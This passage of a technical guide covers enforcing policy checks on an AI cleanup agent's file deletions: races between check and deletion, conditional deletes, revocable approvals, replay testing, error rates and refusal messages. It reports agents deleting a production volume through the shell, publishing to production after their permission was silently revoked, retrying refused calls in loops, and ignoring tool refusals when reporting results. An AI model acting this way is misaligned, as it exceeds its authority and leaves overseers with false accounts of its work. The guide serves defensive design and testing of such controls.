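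Railway offers some tokens that cover only a single workspace or project, so Crane goes too far in calling every Railway token "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. The token on his machine, however, was an account token, which Railway's *Public API* describes as the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. But the three levels differ in which resources a token reaches, and as he describes them, none would have limited this one to web addresses.

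### Which check would have met the call

| Place of the check | Would it have met the call? |
|---|---|
| Handler on a tool for deleting volumes | No, the agent used the shell |
| Handler on the shell tool | Yes, if it recognised `volumeDelete` in the command |
| Gateway in front of the agent's tools | No, the request went straight to Railway's API |
| Railway's dashboard | No, the agent didn't use it |
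| Railway's API | Yes |
| The code that removes the volume, behind both the dashboard and the API | Yes |

Railway already had a safeguard in its dashboard, where volumes that a customer deleted remained recoverable for 48 hours. Deletions through the API were final. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, an employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. In a separate article, Abdelwahab describes the delayed deletion as a workflow that marks the volume and calculates a date for its removal. The API did not use this workflow. A check inside the storage service covers every deletion only if all the service's interfaces route deletions through it.

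According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, volumes deleted through the API now also stay recoverable for 48 hours. Railway also delays the deletion of backups and has promised to review how customers create tokens. These changes make a mistake reversible, but they don't test whether a deletion is legitimate. The owner still has to notice the mistake within 48 hours, and if the deletion happens on a Friday afternoon, that period ends during the weekend.

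A check on the call under the bucket's mixed rule would have denied it, because there was neither a hazard match nor a ticket. PocketOS could not add such a rule to Railway's API, but it could have kept the token off the agent's machine and sent Railway requests through its own program, which held the token and applied the rule.

### Facts that change after the check

Suppose version 7 has no backup, so the only ground for deleting it is the ticket.

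```
08:00:00   The enforcement point looks up the ticket, which is approved
08:00:01   The policy engine returns "permit"
08:00:02   The release manager cancels the ticket
08:00:03   The storage service deletes version 7
```

The engine correctly approved the deletion, but the owner then decided to keep the file, and the agent deleted it anyway. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Between the check and the deletion, a lawyer could also place a hold on the file, or someone could delete the backup on which the decision relied. If the request names only the file and not its version, a developer could upload a new version in that time, and the agent would delete that one.

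A long interval is much more dangerous than a short one. Assume that, for any given file, a change that should stop the deletion occurs once every 30 days on average and at random times. These are illustrative figures:

```
Deletion four hours after the check    4 h / 720 h          = 0.56%
Deletion two seconds after the check   2 s / 2,592,000 s    = 0.00008%
```

Repeating the whole check just before the deletion therefore removes nearly all accidental races, but it is less effective against deliberate ones. A change in those two seconds is far more likely than the calculation assumes if an attacker can delay the deletion, or if a notification has just announced the deletion and the owner cancels it in response.

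### Conditional deletes

A conditional delete closes the remaining interval by sending the condition with the deletion. In HTTP, the protocol of the web, the sender can add an `If-Match` header with the ETag of the file it checked:

```
DELETE /installers/installer-4.2.zip
If-Match: "a41f"
```

The server compares this value with the file's current ETag and deletes the file only if they are equal. Otherwise it returns the error 412, "Precondition Failed". The server must perform the comparison and the deletion as one indivisible step, because otherwise the file could change between them.

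The header also helps when a reply gets lost. If the storage service deletes the file but the confirmation never arrives, the agent may send the request again. By then a developer may have uploaded a clean replacement under the same name. The repeated request carries the old ETag, so it fails instead of deleting the replacement.

Kubernetes accepts two such preconditions in a delete request. One is the object's `uid`, which stays the same for the object's lifetime and keeps the request from deleting a newer object with the same name. The other is `resourceVersion`, which changes whenever the object is updated, so even an update unrelated to the reason for the deletion makes the request fail.

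### Which changes should stop a deletion

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often such checks stop actions that were still safe. They defined sixteen operations that an agent might carry out on computer systems, such as restarting a job or granting a role, and stated conditions for each. One operation deletes an "orphan" artifact, a stored file that nothing refers to. Its conditions are that the artifact has no references, has not already been deleted and is intact, and that the policy allows the deletion.

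The researchers built the operations in PostgreSQL, a database system, and had a second program change the data just before the write. Some changes broke a condition and others were harmless. Three kinds of guard decided at the moment of the write whether to go ahead:

| Change just before the deletion | Guard that blocks on any change | Guard that compares the artifact's version | Guard that tests the conditions again |
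|---|---|---|---|
| The policy no longer allows the deletion | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit updates the artifact's record | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring program writes a note elsewhere | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Each guard faced 3,520 scripted decisions, including 1,600 with a harmless change.

| Check | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Harmless races blocked | Safely completed, share of all decisions |
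|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any change | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Conditions | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Testing the conditions scores higher than writing without a check because the last column includes cases in which the other program had already produced the right result.

The separate check did no better than no check because the experiment placed every change between the check and the write. The 45.5% therefore applies only when a change falls in that gap. In further runs, where changes came at random times, the separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. The gap was a fraction of a millisecond on a local database, but it is longer when an enforcement point queries a scanner, a backup service and a ticket system over a network.

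Zheng and colleagues also replayed 3,456 proposals from three small language models, and the guards ranked in the same order. One variant of the version guard, which used the version number the model had written into its proposal, let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the data had just advanced to that number. When the surrounding software recorded the version itself, no unsafe write got through. For the bucket, the enforcement point should fill in the ETag and ignore any value the agent supplies.

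### Hazards outside the stated conditions

A guard that tests conditions can test only those that someone has written down. The researchers added five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, including an expired approval and a new reference to the artifact in a separate table. The condition-testing guard let all five through in every trial. The other two guards stopped three of the five, because those changes also altered the record those guards monitored. Neither stopped the new reference, which left the artifact's own record unchanged.

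For a deletion, the new reference is the important case. Suppose a web editor adds a link to `installer-3.0.zip` while the agent is deleting it. The file's version and ETag stay the same, but customers will find a broken link. Zheng and colleagues tested two repairs, with 100 trials for each situation:

| Check when deleting | Unsafe deletions if the reference was already saved | Unsafe deletions if someone was saving it at that moment |
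|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 100% | 100% |
| Also looks for references | 0% | 100% |
| Also looks for references, after taking a lock | 0% | 0% |

A deletion's check can miss a reference that another program is adding at the same time, because the database may answer from a snapshot it took before the new reference was committed. To prevent this, both programs must first lock the artifact's record. If the other program locks it first, the deletion waits for that program to finish, then checks for references and finds the new one. Locking raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. But it works only if every program that adds references also takes the lock, and the company may not control all of those programs.

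The results don't show that the condition test is the best choice everywhere. The researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, used small models, and designed both the guards and the program that judged them. How well each guard suits a deletion also depends on how often the target changes. Version 7 of an installer never changes, so comparing its ETag will rarely block a legitimate deletion and may catch a hazard the rule omits. The licence database gains a record every nine seconds on average, so comparing the version of the whole database would block almost every legitimate deletion. A guard for that database has to test the conditions instead.

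### When the approval is in another system

A conditional delete can compare only values the storage service holds. The company's tickets are in a different system, and cancelling one doesn't change the file's ETag.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes "commit-time authorization", which requires at least one complete and current justification to cover the exact action at the moment it happens. In one experiment, separate services handled approvals and stored support tickets, and the experimenter withdrew an approval while the stored ticket remained unchanged.

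| What happened to the approval | `If-Match` only | Approval checked again before the write | Single-use reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Write applied | Write applied | Write applied |
| Withdrawn before the check | Write applied | Refused | Refused |
| Withdrawn after the check | Write applied | Write applied | Refused |
| Withdrawn, but a new approval covers the action | Write applied | Write applied | Write applied |

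All 15 runs of each combination gave the same result. A reservation is a short-lived permission that the approval service issues for one exact action. The receiving service consumes it in the same step as the write, so it can't be reused.

If the owner withdraws approval after the service issues the reservation, the action can still go ahead until the reservation expires. Shortening the reservation reduces this risk but causes more refusals. In tests with sixteen simultaneous workers in one program, almost none of the actions finished within 100 milliseconds, while about 99% finished within one second if they had different targets. With the workers in separate programs on cloud machines, at least 95% finished within 100 milliseconds. When all sixteen had the same target, only one succeeded, because its write changed the version. This is the right result for a deletion, though it would be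 a problem for updates.

CommitGate, the program that checks the justifications, adds little delay compared with a simpler authorisation program that used the same reservations. It took on average 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit a request, and the complete path took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Both programs check requests, so these figures don't show how much delay a company would add by introducing a check where it had none.

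In another experiment, coding agents fixed a bug, tested the fix and tried to publish it to production. After each agent had read its permission to publish there, the experimenter silently revoked it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four runs each. When the publishing service checked only that the code was unchanged, it applied all twelve writes despite the revoked permission. When it also checked that the agent still had permission, it applied none. In eleven of the twelve runs with the permission check, the agent then published to staging, for which it had separate permission, and in the other it stopped.

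The zero follows from the design, since the service refuses anything without a live permission. The agents' behaviour is more informative. None of them checked the permission's status before first trying to publish, although they had a command for this. All the code passed its tests, so a company that judged these runs by task success would have counted the twelve unauthorised publications as successes.

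### Approvals that cover something else

Even a live approval may not cover what the agent does. Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories about since-fixed flaws in the agents OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. For example, an OpenClaw user might approve `sh ./script.sh`, and the agent could run it after someone had rewritten the script.

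In the other twelve, the product ran more than the user had approved, such as a command with arguments that the display had left out, or the same command in a different folder. Nothing had changed between approval and execution, so checking again whether the approval was still live would not have helped. For a deletion, approval to empty the folder `rejected` must not cover the same command in the folder that holds the current installers. The comparisons in `ticket_valid` prevent this, provided that the enforcement point applies them to the request it actually sends to the storage service. If the approved action is a script, the ticket should include the script's hash.

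The seventeen advisories suggest that timing isn't the only problem, but thirteen of them concern OpenClaw, so they don't indicate how common the reported flaws are across agents.

### Evidence that does not belong together

Several pieces of genuine, current evidence can together satisfy a rule even though none of them supports the others. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. Suppose the company adopts a stricter rule that requires both a ticket and a backup but looks up each by file name. A live ticket approves the deletion of version 7 of `installer-4.2.zip`. A developer has since uploaded version 8, and the latest backup contains only version 8, so the rule passes with a ticket and a backup for different versions.

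| Question in the rule | Answer | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a live ticket for this file? | Yes | Version 7 |
| Is there a usable backup of this file? | Yes | Version 8 |

Both conditions hold, so the rule permits the deletion. If the agent deletes version 7, the company loses its only copy, and if it deletes version 8, it removes a clean file that nobody agreed to delete. Both records are still current, so checking them again at commit time would not change the result.

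The bucket's policy avoids this by comparing each piece of evidence with the version in the request. That is not sufficient for approvals, however. Suppose the company requires signatures from two owners. One signs a request to delete version 7 and keep an encrypted copy for 90 days. The other signs a different request, to delete version 7 without a copy. Both signatures name the right version and the right operation, but neither request has two signatures. Each signature therefore needs the number of the request it belongs to:

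```rego
signatures_match if {
    input.first_signature.request_id == input.request_id
    input.second_signature.request_id == input.request_id
    input.first_signature.signer != input.second_signature.signer
}
```

The ticket system must never reuse a request number, and the agent must not be able to choose one. The scanner produces its results before anyone has made a request, so the version number and the hash tie them to the target, rather than a request number.

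In a test with LangChain, a framework for building agents, Santos-Grueiro combined current claims from two approvals. The check rejected them because their identifiers differed, but it allowed the write when he removed the identifier comparison. He constructed all his examples of pooling, and none of the seventeen advisories describes one. The comparison takes a few lines in the policy, so it is worth including even if the attack turns out to be rare.

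### Joining the facts for version 7

No single mechanism keeps every fact current until the deletion, so the company needs several:

| Fact | What could change after the decision | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A developer uploads a new version | The request names the version and includes its ETag |
| Legal hold or retention duty | A lawyer adds one | The storage service enforces it as part of the deletion |
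| Ticket | The owner cancels it, or another request uses it | A single-use reservation |
| Backup | Someone deletes it | A lock on the copy |
| Scan result | The scanner's makers withdraw the detection | Another lookup just before the deletion |
| Number of recent deletions | Other requests finish in the meantime | A place in the count, reserved before the decision |

If the agent has made 20 deletions, is allowed one more, and sends ten requests at once, the engine could read a count of 20 for each request and permit all ten. If the enforcement point reserves a place in the count before each decision, only the first request can pass. It releases the place if the deletion fails.

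An ordinary storage service can't use up a ticket reservation, so there is a short interval between using the reservation and deleting the file. From the moment the enforcement point uses the reservation, the ticket system can refuse cancellations and notify the owner that the deletion has begun, so that the owner never receives confirmation of a cancellation that came too late. For the scan result, the company can accept the small remaining risk, because a deletion based on the scan result also requires a backup.

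The enforcement point should re-evaluate the whole rule just before the deletion, not only the condition that led to the permit. If the ticket for version 7 has lapsed but the file now has a hazard match and a usable backup, the rule still permits the deletion. In Santos-Grueiro's model, a service that checks only the original justification refuses an action even when another complete justification supports it.

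Soft deletion changes when this last check has to happen. If the agent's request only hides the file for 30 days, the company can delay the real deletion until day 30, which becomes the commit time. On day 12 a lawyer might place a hold on the file, or on day 20 a customer might report that the installer was harmless. The job that removes the file therefore has to submit the request to the policy engine again, with fresh evidence and, if the deletion depends on a ticket, one that is still valid.

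## Testing the rule and handling its refusals

Unit tests show that the bucket's policy returns the decisions its authors intended, but not whether the owners of the files would want those decisions. The error rates so far also rest on illustrative figures, such as a 2% chance that an illegitimate request has a hazard match. The company can replace them with measurements in five steps:

1. Replay past deletion requests through the rule without enforcing its decisions.
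2. Ask the owners to label a sample of the requests as legitimate or illegitimate.
3. Calculate false denials and wrong permits, for the whole rule and for each condition.
4. Enforce the rule, starting with a small part of the bucket.
5. Repeat the first three steps after every change.

### Replaying past requests

The old deny-list refused every deletion, but the agent's requests are still in the logs, so the engine can replay them to test the new rule. Each replay needs the evidence as it stood when the agent made the request. For example, version 7 of `installer-4.2.zip` has a backup today, but if the agent asked to delete it before the nightly backup, a replay with today's records would return "permit" when the right answer was "refer".

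If the logs lack this evidence, the company can run the engine in shadow mode for a few weeks, recording a decision on every live request without enforcing it. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway for a company's language-model traffic that introduces new controls this way. Allowing every deletion would be dangerous, so the old ban has to stay in force during the trial.

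The records should let someone repeat a decision and detect tampering without access to the agent's reasoning or the live systems. This standard comes from *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do. Meeting it here means keeping the full input, the version of the rule, the versions of lists such as `known_malware`, and the decision with its reason.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) shows how a replay can expose a faulty rule. Its program uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, then replays them over recordings of an agent that worked without them. The recordings come from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with automatic scoring. The telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model wrote a rule that banned payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time they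 should be sent. In runs that completed their task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition would have refused none of 44 requests to reactivate a phone line, so only its use for payment requests needed repair.

This rule had passed the program's structural checks, which look for rules that cannot work at all. One such rule, derived from "authenticate the user before any action", blocked the two lookup tools that perform authentication. A similar mistake in the bucket would be a rule that blocks every action on a file without a backup, including the request for a backup. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline tasks and 13% for the retail tasks.

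A replay cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal, because the recording continues as if the call had gone through. In the airline tasks, the rules would have refused 31 of 43 flight changes in successful runs. Most refusals in the replay happened because the agent made a second change on a single confirmation from the customer. A live agent can ask again. When Yu and colleagues enforced the rules, the agent completed 47.6% of the airline tasks, compared with 39.2% before. A high refusal rate in a replay is therefore a reason to inspect a rule, but it does not prove the rule wrong.

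### Labelling a sample

Owners should judge each request by what they know now, including facts that emerged after the request, such as an alarm turning out to be false. They should label requests before they see the rule's decision, and "unclear" should be one of the labels. The company counts unclear requests separately. Two owners should label some of the same requests to show how often they agree.

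Comparing the rule with another set of rules or with a language model's opinion can save the owners' time, but it can also miss wrong refusals. Yu and colleagues tried both comparisons. Their independent, hand-written rules agreed with all 228 refusals in the airline replay, but a closer reading found that four of those refusals blocked cabin upgrades that the policy allowed. The policy forbids changing basic economy flights but permits changing the cabin, and neither set of rules included this distinction.

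The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disagreed with the hand-written rules on 77 of 159 calls. In 30 of these cases, the transcripts showed that the model had the facts wrong. For example, it judged some bookings too old for a 24-hour cancellation window when customers had made them 23 hours earlier. Another 43 disagreements were about interpretation, such as whether one "yes" covers several changes. The company can use a model to sort requests for the owners, but the owners should supply the labels. They should also decide questions of interpretation beforehand, such as whether a wish to remove "installer 4.2" covers every version.

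### Calculating both error rates

Suppose the company replays 1,000 requests, and the owners label every request that the rule did not permit, plus 200 randomly chosen requests that it did permit.

| Decision in the replay | Requests | Labelled | Legitimate | Illegitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 860 | 200 | 198 | 2 |
| Refer or quarantine | 40 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Deny | 100 | 100 | 25 | 75 |

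The labelled permits represent all 860, so the company has to scale them up:

```
Illegitimate permits   860 x 2 / 200          = 8.6
Legitimate permits     860 - 8.6              = 851.4

False denials          25 / (851.4 + 30 + 25) = 25 / 906.4  = 2.8%
Wrong permits          8.6 / (8.6 + 10 + 75)  = 8.6 / 93.6  = 9.2%
```

The wrong permit rate depends on just two labelled requests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to about 27 illegitimate permits among the 860, which corresponds to a wrong permit rate between about 2% and 24%. The company should label many more permits, and all of them if it can.

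A safeguard can reduce false permits by increasing false refusals, or the reverse. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) compared two versions of a safeguard. On one policy, the version with unchecked inputs reduced false permits from 30% to 8%, but it also withheld 54% of the access that the policy grants. A comparison of false permits alone would have favored that version.

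A false denial rate of zero is also suspicious. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports no false denials in 1,000 simulated trials, but attributes this to the simulation's clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and expects some false denials in real use. It recommends tracking which kinds of legitimate request are denied. In the bucket, false denials might mostly involve new files, which would suggest backing them up sooner.

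The same labels give p and q for each condition. For example, if 860 of 906 legitimate requests had a hazard match, p for that condition would be 0.95. The company can then recalculate the combinations of conditions with its own figures and check directly how often conditions hold at the same time.

### Measuring the precision of each check

The company should also trace each denial to the check that caused it and calculate that check's precision, the share of its refusals that were correct. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) shows how much precision can vary within one set of checks.

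The researchers worked with the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The simulated booking system carries out any well-formed change, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they observed, the agent left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. They added four checks that read the booking before each change and refused changes that broke a rule. The checks were ordinary code and used no language model.

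The inexpensive model GPT-4o mini attempted each of 50 tasks five times without the checks and five times with them. Its success rate rose from 29.6% (74 of 250 attempts) to 42.0% (105 of 250) with the checks. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check refused something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In a replication with 15 new attempts per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

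To measure precision, the researchers compared each refused change with the benchmark's correct solution. A refusal counted as correct if that solution also avoided the change.

| Check | Refusals | Right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| The agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| The baggage change follows the allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
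| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy rules (not among the final four) | 18 | 15 | 83% |

Together, the checks were right in 257 of 320 refusals, or 80%, but the baggage check was nearly always wrong. The cancellation check was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate, so it probably accounts for most of the improvement.

These results concern airline bookings, not deletions, and the researchers wrote and tested the checks on the same tasks. The improvement disappeared where tools already enforced the rules. In eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A bug that refused corrected requests explains most of the drop. In another benchmark, a check that looked for nonexistent tools never refused anything. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% on the airline tasks, but the researchers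 did not repeat that test.

The company can use precision to decide which condition to repair. If most refusals caused by the 24-hour limit on scan results are false denials, it can extend the limit or have the enforcement point request a new scan automatically.

### Tests that differ in one fact

Past requests usually differ in several facts at once, so it is hard to tell which one changed the decision. A paired test sends two requests that differ in only one fact. The company can run the pairs on a copy of the bucket with the real scanner, ticket system and enforcement point. This also reveals faults outside the policy text, such as a lookup that returns the wrong version's record.

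| Fact that differs | Decision without it | Decision with it |
|---|---|---|
| An owner cancels the only ticket just before the deletion | Permit | Deny |
| Someone deletes the backup after its restore test | Permit | Refer |
| A lawyer places a hold on the file | Permit | Deny |
| A text file in the bucket claims that `installer-4.1.zip` is infected | Deny | Deny |
| The agent describes its request as urgent | Deny | Deny |
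| The agent uses its shell instead of the deletion tool | Deny | Deny |

The last three pairs are as useful as the others because a fact that should not matter could still affect the decision. In one airline task that tested this, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation. The agents that Reddy and colleagues tested handled the task correctly in all 16 runs with the checks, but in at most 1 of 16 without them.

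Each test in a pair has to start from the same state. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) replays one request unchanged under four policies and resets the service before each replay. The comparison excludes the agent's next action after a denial because the conversations have diverged by then. The company can compare old and new versions of its rule the same way.

### How many trials are enough

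Suppose the company tests 300 independent illegitimate requests and the rule permits none of them. The true wrong permit rate could still be above zero. If it is x, the chance of seeing no wrong permit in 300 trials is (1 − x)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of x that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 - x)^300 = 0.05
          x = 1 - 0.05^(1/300)
            = 0.00994, or about 1%
```

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

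| Illegitimate requests tested, with no wrong permit | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the rule wrongly permits one of the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

Only illegitimate requests count toward the bound, because a legitimate one cannot produce a wrong permit. If 90% of the agent's requests are legitimate, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 illegitimate ones, and the bound is 9.5%. The company would need about 3,000 past requests to lower the bound to 1%. It can also write illegitimate requests itself, but the bound then covers only the kinds of mistakes its testers thought of.

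The trials also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of one mistaken request for `installer-4.1.zip` are worth little more than one trial. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) gives this warning about its own replay of refused calls, which repeats the same tasks and models. The replication by Reddy and colleagues is similarly limited because it made new attempts at the same 50 tasks. A lucky run is therefore an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but the replication doesn't show that the checks work on other tasks. The choice of test cases can matter as much as their number. On eight tasks selected because they contained many of the targeted failures, the improvement was 30 points instead of 12.4.

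### Enforcing the rule and testing it again

The company can start by narrowing the old ban for one folder and enforcing the new rule there. Limits based on a running count need care on the first day. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes a gateway in which a newly enforced limit counts earlier use in the current period and can block requests immediately. The bucket's limit of 20 deletions in 24 hours would likewise count deletions made before the change. The gateway also shows administrators which version it has saved and which it is enforcing, so they don't attribute results to a rule that isn't active yet.

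A change to the scanner, the ticket system or the agent's model requires another test, just as a change to the rule does. A new model can make different requests, which changes each check's precision even if the check's code stays the same. With GPT-5.2, the airline checks worsened results on three tasks. But when Yu and colleagues used their own ten airline rules, unchanged, with a second model, its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%.

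The company should also track how much useful work the agent completes. With the first model, the rules reduced the share of changes that broke the encoded policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. Retail success hardly changed, but in separate workplace messaging tasks without attacks, similar rules cut success from 90.5% to 14.3%. Those rules let the agent write only to targets the user had named, while many legitimate tasks required it to find the target by reading. The cleanup agent also finds its targets by reading scanner alerts, so a rule that accepted only file names typed by a person would refuse most of its legitimate requests.

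Evidence on the overall effect of refusals is mixed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that, for all three models, airline and retail trials in which its system denied something had higher success than matching trials without enforcement. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found a small loss in success, which depended partly on the refusal's content.

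### What a refusal should tell the agent

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on 278 τ²-bench tasks under three conditions. In one, the agents called tools directly, with no guard. In the other two, a policy program checked every call. When it refused a call, it returned either just a notice that the call had not run, or that notice plus the failed rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

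| | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions that later met the requirement and ran | None | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |
| Policy refusals followed by the same call, refused again | None | 30% | 22% |

The loss under bare refusals, compared with no guard, is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect. The smaller loss under refusals with explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.21), as could the 2-point difference between the two kinds of refusal (p = 0.13). There is stronger evidence that explanations help agents meet a missing requirement (p = 0.02).

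*MetaPermit* (2026) reports a similar result. Its agent completed the user's task in 50% of cases after a detailed refusal, compared with 35% after a silent one. Attacks succeeded in none of the 70 test cases with detailed refusals and in two with silent ones. The explanations therefore did not visibly help attackers, but two cases are too few to show that explanations hinder attacks.

An explanation can also show an agent which evidence to manufacture, such as a second scan result under another detector's name.

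Hiding the unmet condition from the agent gives little protection, because an agent can learn from refusals alone. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), models drew up plans that depended on facts they were supposed to ask people about. GLM-5.3 Flash asked an average of only 0.6 questions per task, yet its error score fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after at most two rejections. Once the company's audit has confirmed that the agent cannot write the evidence the rule checks, naming the missing condition carries little risk and helps the agent meet it legitimately sooner.

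For version 7 before its backup, the reply could be:

```json
{
  "decision": "refer",
  "missing": "usable backup of installer-4.2.zip, version 7",
  "issuer": "backup service",
  "status": "file quarantined, reviewer notified",
  "next_step": "request an early backup",
  "retry": "after notice that the backup passed its tests"
}
```

The refusal message leaves out the policy's field names, numerical limits and list of accepted detectors, because the agent doesn't need them to fix the problem honestly. Engineers can find the full reason for the refusal in the decision log. If a legal hold blocks the deletion, the message should state only that the agent may not delete the file and should not retry, since details of a lawsuit may be confidential.

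The wording of the refusal message needs testing too. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), some agents received detailed guidance after a tool failed, including an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. In every case where this guidance did worse than a neutral message, GPT-4o mini made no further tool calls, although six tools were still available. The researchers couldn't determine which part of the guidance was responsible. A short reply with one next step is probably safer than a list of prohibitions.

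When it refuses a deletion, the enforcement point should not suggest a different target. Sankar and colleagues also built a program that searches for a similar call the policy would allow. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, most often by redirecting a refund to the original payment method. This can work for a refund, but the closest permitted alternative to a refused deletion may be deleting another file, and proof that the rule allows this would not show that anyone wants it.

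### Loops and referral to a person

Some agents keep trying after a clear refusal. In one airline task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly hit the same check and failed all five attempts. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), a refusal named the missing fields, but one model sent the same faulty call four more times and another tried four different faulty calls. A counter of identical calls would have missed the second model, so the enforcement point should count all refusals for each file version, even when the requests differ.

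After three refusals for version 7, for example, the enforcement point can alert a person and stop evaluating requests for that version until a fact changes. It can also notify an agent waiting for a backup when the backup passes its tests, which removes the most common legitimate reason for a retry.

Most refusals don't need a person. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 refusals by what would have resolved them:

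| What was needed | Refusals | Equivalent for the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool | 534 | Use quarantine instead of deletion |
| An earlier step | 298 | Wait for a scan or a backup |
| Different arguments | 252 | Correct the version number |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 | Report that the version is already gone |
| The customer's approval | 185 | Ask an installer owner |
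| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 | Stop |

Only 185 (11%) needed someone's approval. The proportions come from customer service and will differ for deletions, but sorting refusals this way can keep routine delays out of the reviewers' queue. The company should also combine repeated requests for one file into a single referral, or a looping agent could fill the queue.

An agent may give an inaccurate report after a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that refused unanswerable questions. After a refusal, three agents declined to answer in 84% of cases on average, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined in only 3%. Searching is different from deleting, but a cleanup agent might also ignore a refusal and report that the malware is gone. The alert should therefore stay open until the enforcement point confirms that the file is quarantined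 or deleted.

### When the engine is down

If a check hits an error, the enforcement point can "fail open" and allow the deletion, or "fail closed" and refuse it. Reddy and colleagues' airline checks failed open so that a programming error could not block a legitimate change. LEANGUARD fails closed. If deletions fail open, an attacker who can crash the engine with a malformed request can bypass the check and delete anything the enforcement point can reach.

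The cost of refusing depends on the hazard. Suppose the engine is down for three hours, and customers download version 7 at a rate of 40 copies an hour:

| | Version 7, which contains malware | `installer-3.0.zip`, an old release |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | Up to 120 infected downloads | Three hours of storage |
| Deletion during the outage | Refuse | Refuse |
| Action in the meantime | Quarantine the file and alert the person on call | Try again later |

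When the policy engine is down, ordinary cleanup can wait, but spreading malware has to be contained immediately. Stopping the downloads doesn't require deleting anything, so the enforcement point can keep a small built-in rule that works without the engine and permits only quarantine. The rule should require a current result read directly from the scanner, require each quarantine to name one exact file version, and stop after five files. If the scanner is also down, the person on call can block the downloads.

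Some hazards are harder to contain, such as a malicious program that copies itself between servers. The company should first try to disconnect the affected servers. If only deletion would stop the spread, someone with breakglass access can perform the deletion.

A faulty rule update needn't cause an outage. In the gateway described by *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, a failed update leaves the last working rules in place, and an engine that starts without valid rules refuses to serve requests. This also suits deletions, but the old rules may lack a protection the update was meant to add, so the enforcement point should also stop permitting deletions if the update still hasn't succeeded after, say, an hour. The company can test this on the copy of the bucket by switching off the engine and asking to delete both files.

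## Choosing between a blanket deny-list and a conditional rule

A conditional rule needs a scanner, tested backups, a ticket system and regular measurement, while a ban on deletion needs hardly any of this. A company should therefore check whether the rule is worth the extra work. That depends on whether the ban would stop every deletion and how much worse a wrong deletion is than a false denial.

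### Two kinds of ban

Some deny-lists check the text of each command before the agent runs it and block any command that matches a forbidden pattern. Alternatively, the storage service can ban the delete operation itself. Both would block an ordinary request to delete version 7 of `installer-4.2.zip`, but only a ban in the storage service can block every way of deleting it.

A deny-list of command patterns covers only the commands its writers thought of. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) found that 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 real deny-lists did not fully block what they were meant to. If the storage service enforces the ban, it doesn't need to recognise commands, because any command that deletes a file has to send it a request. The ban still has to cover every account and every other operation that destroys data, such as overwriting a file.

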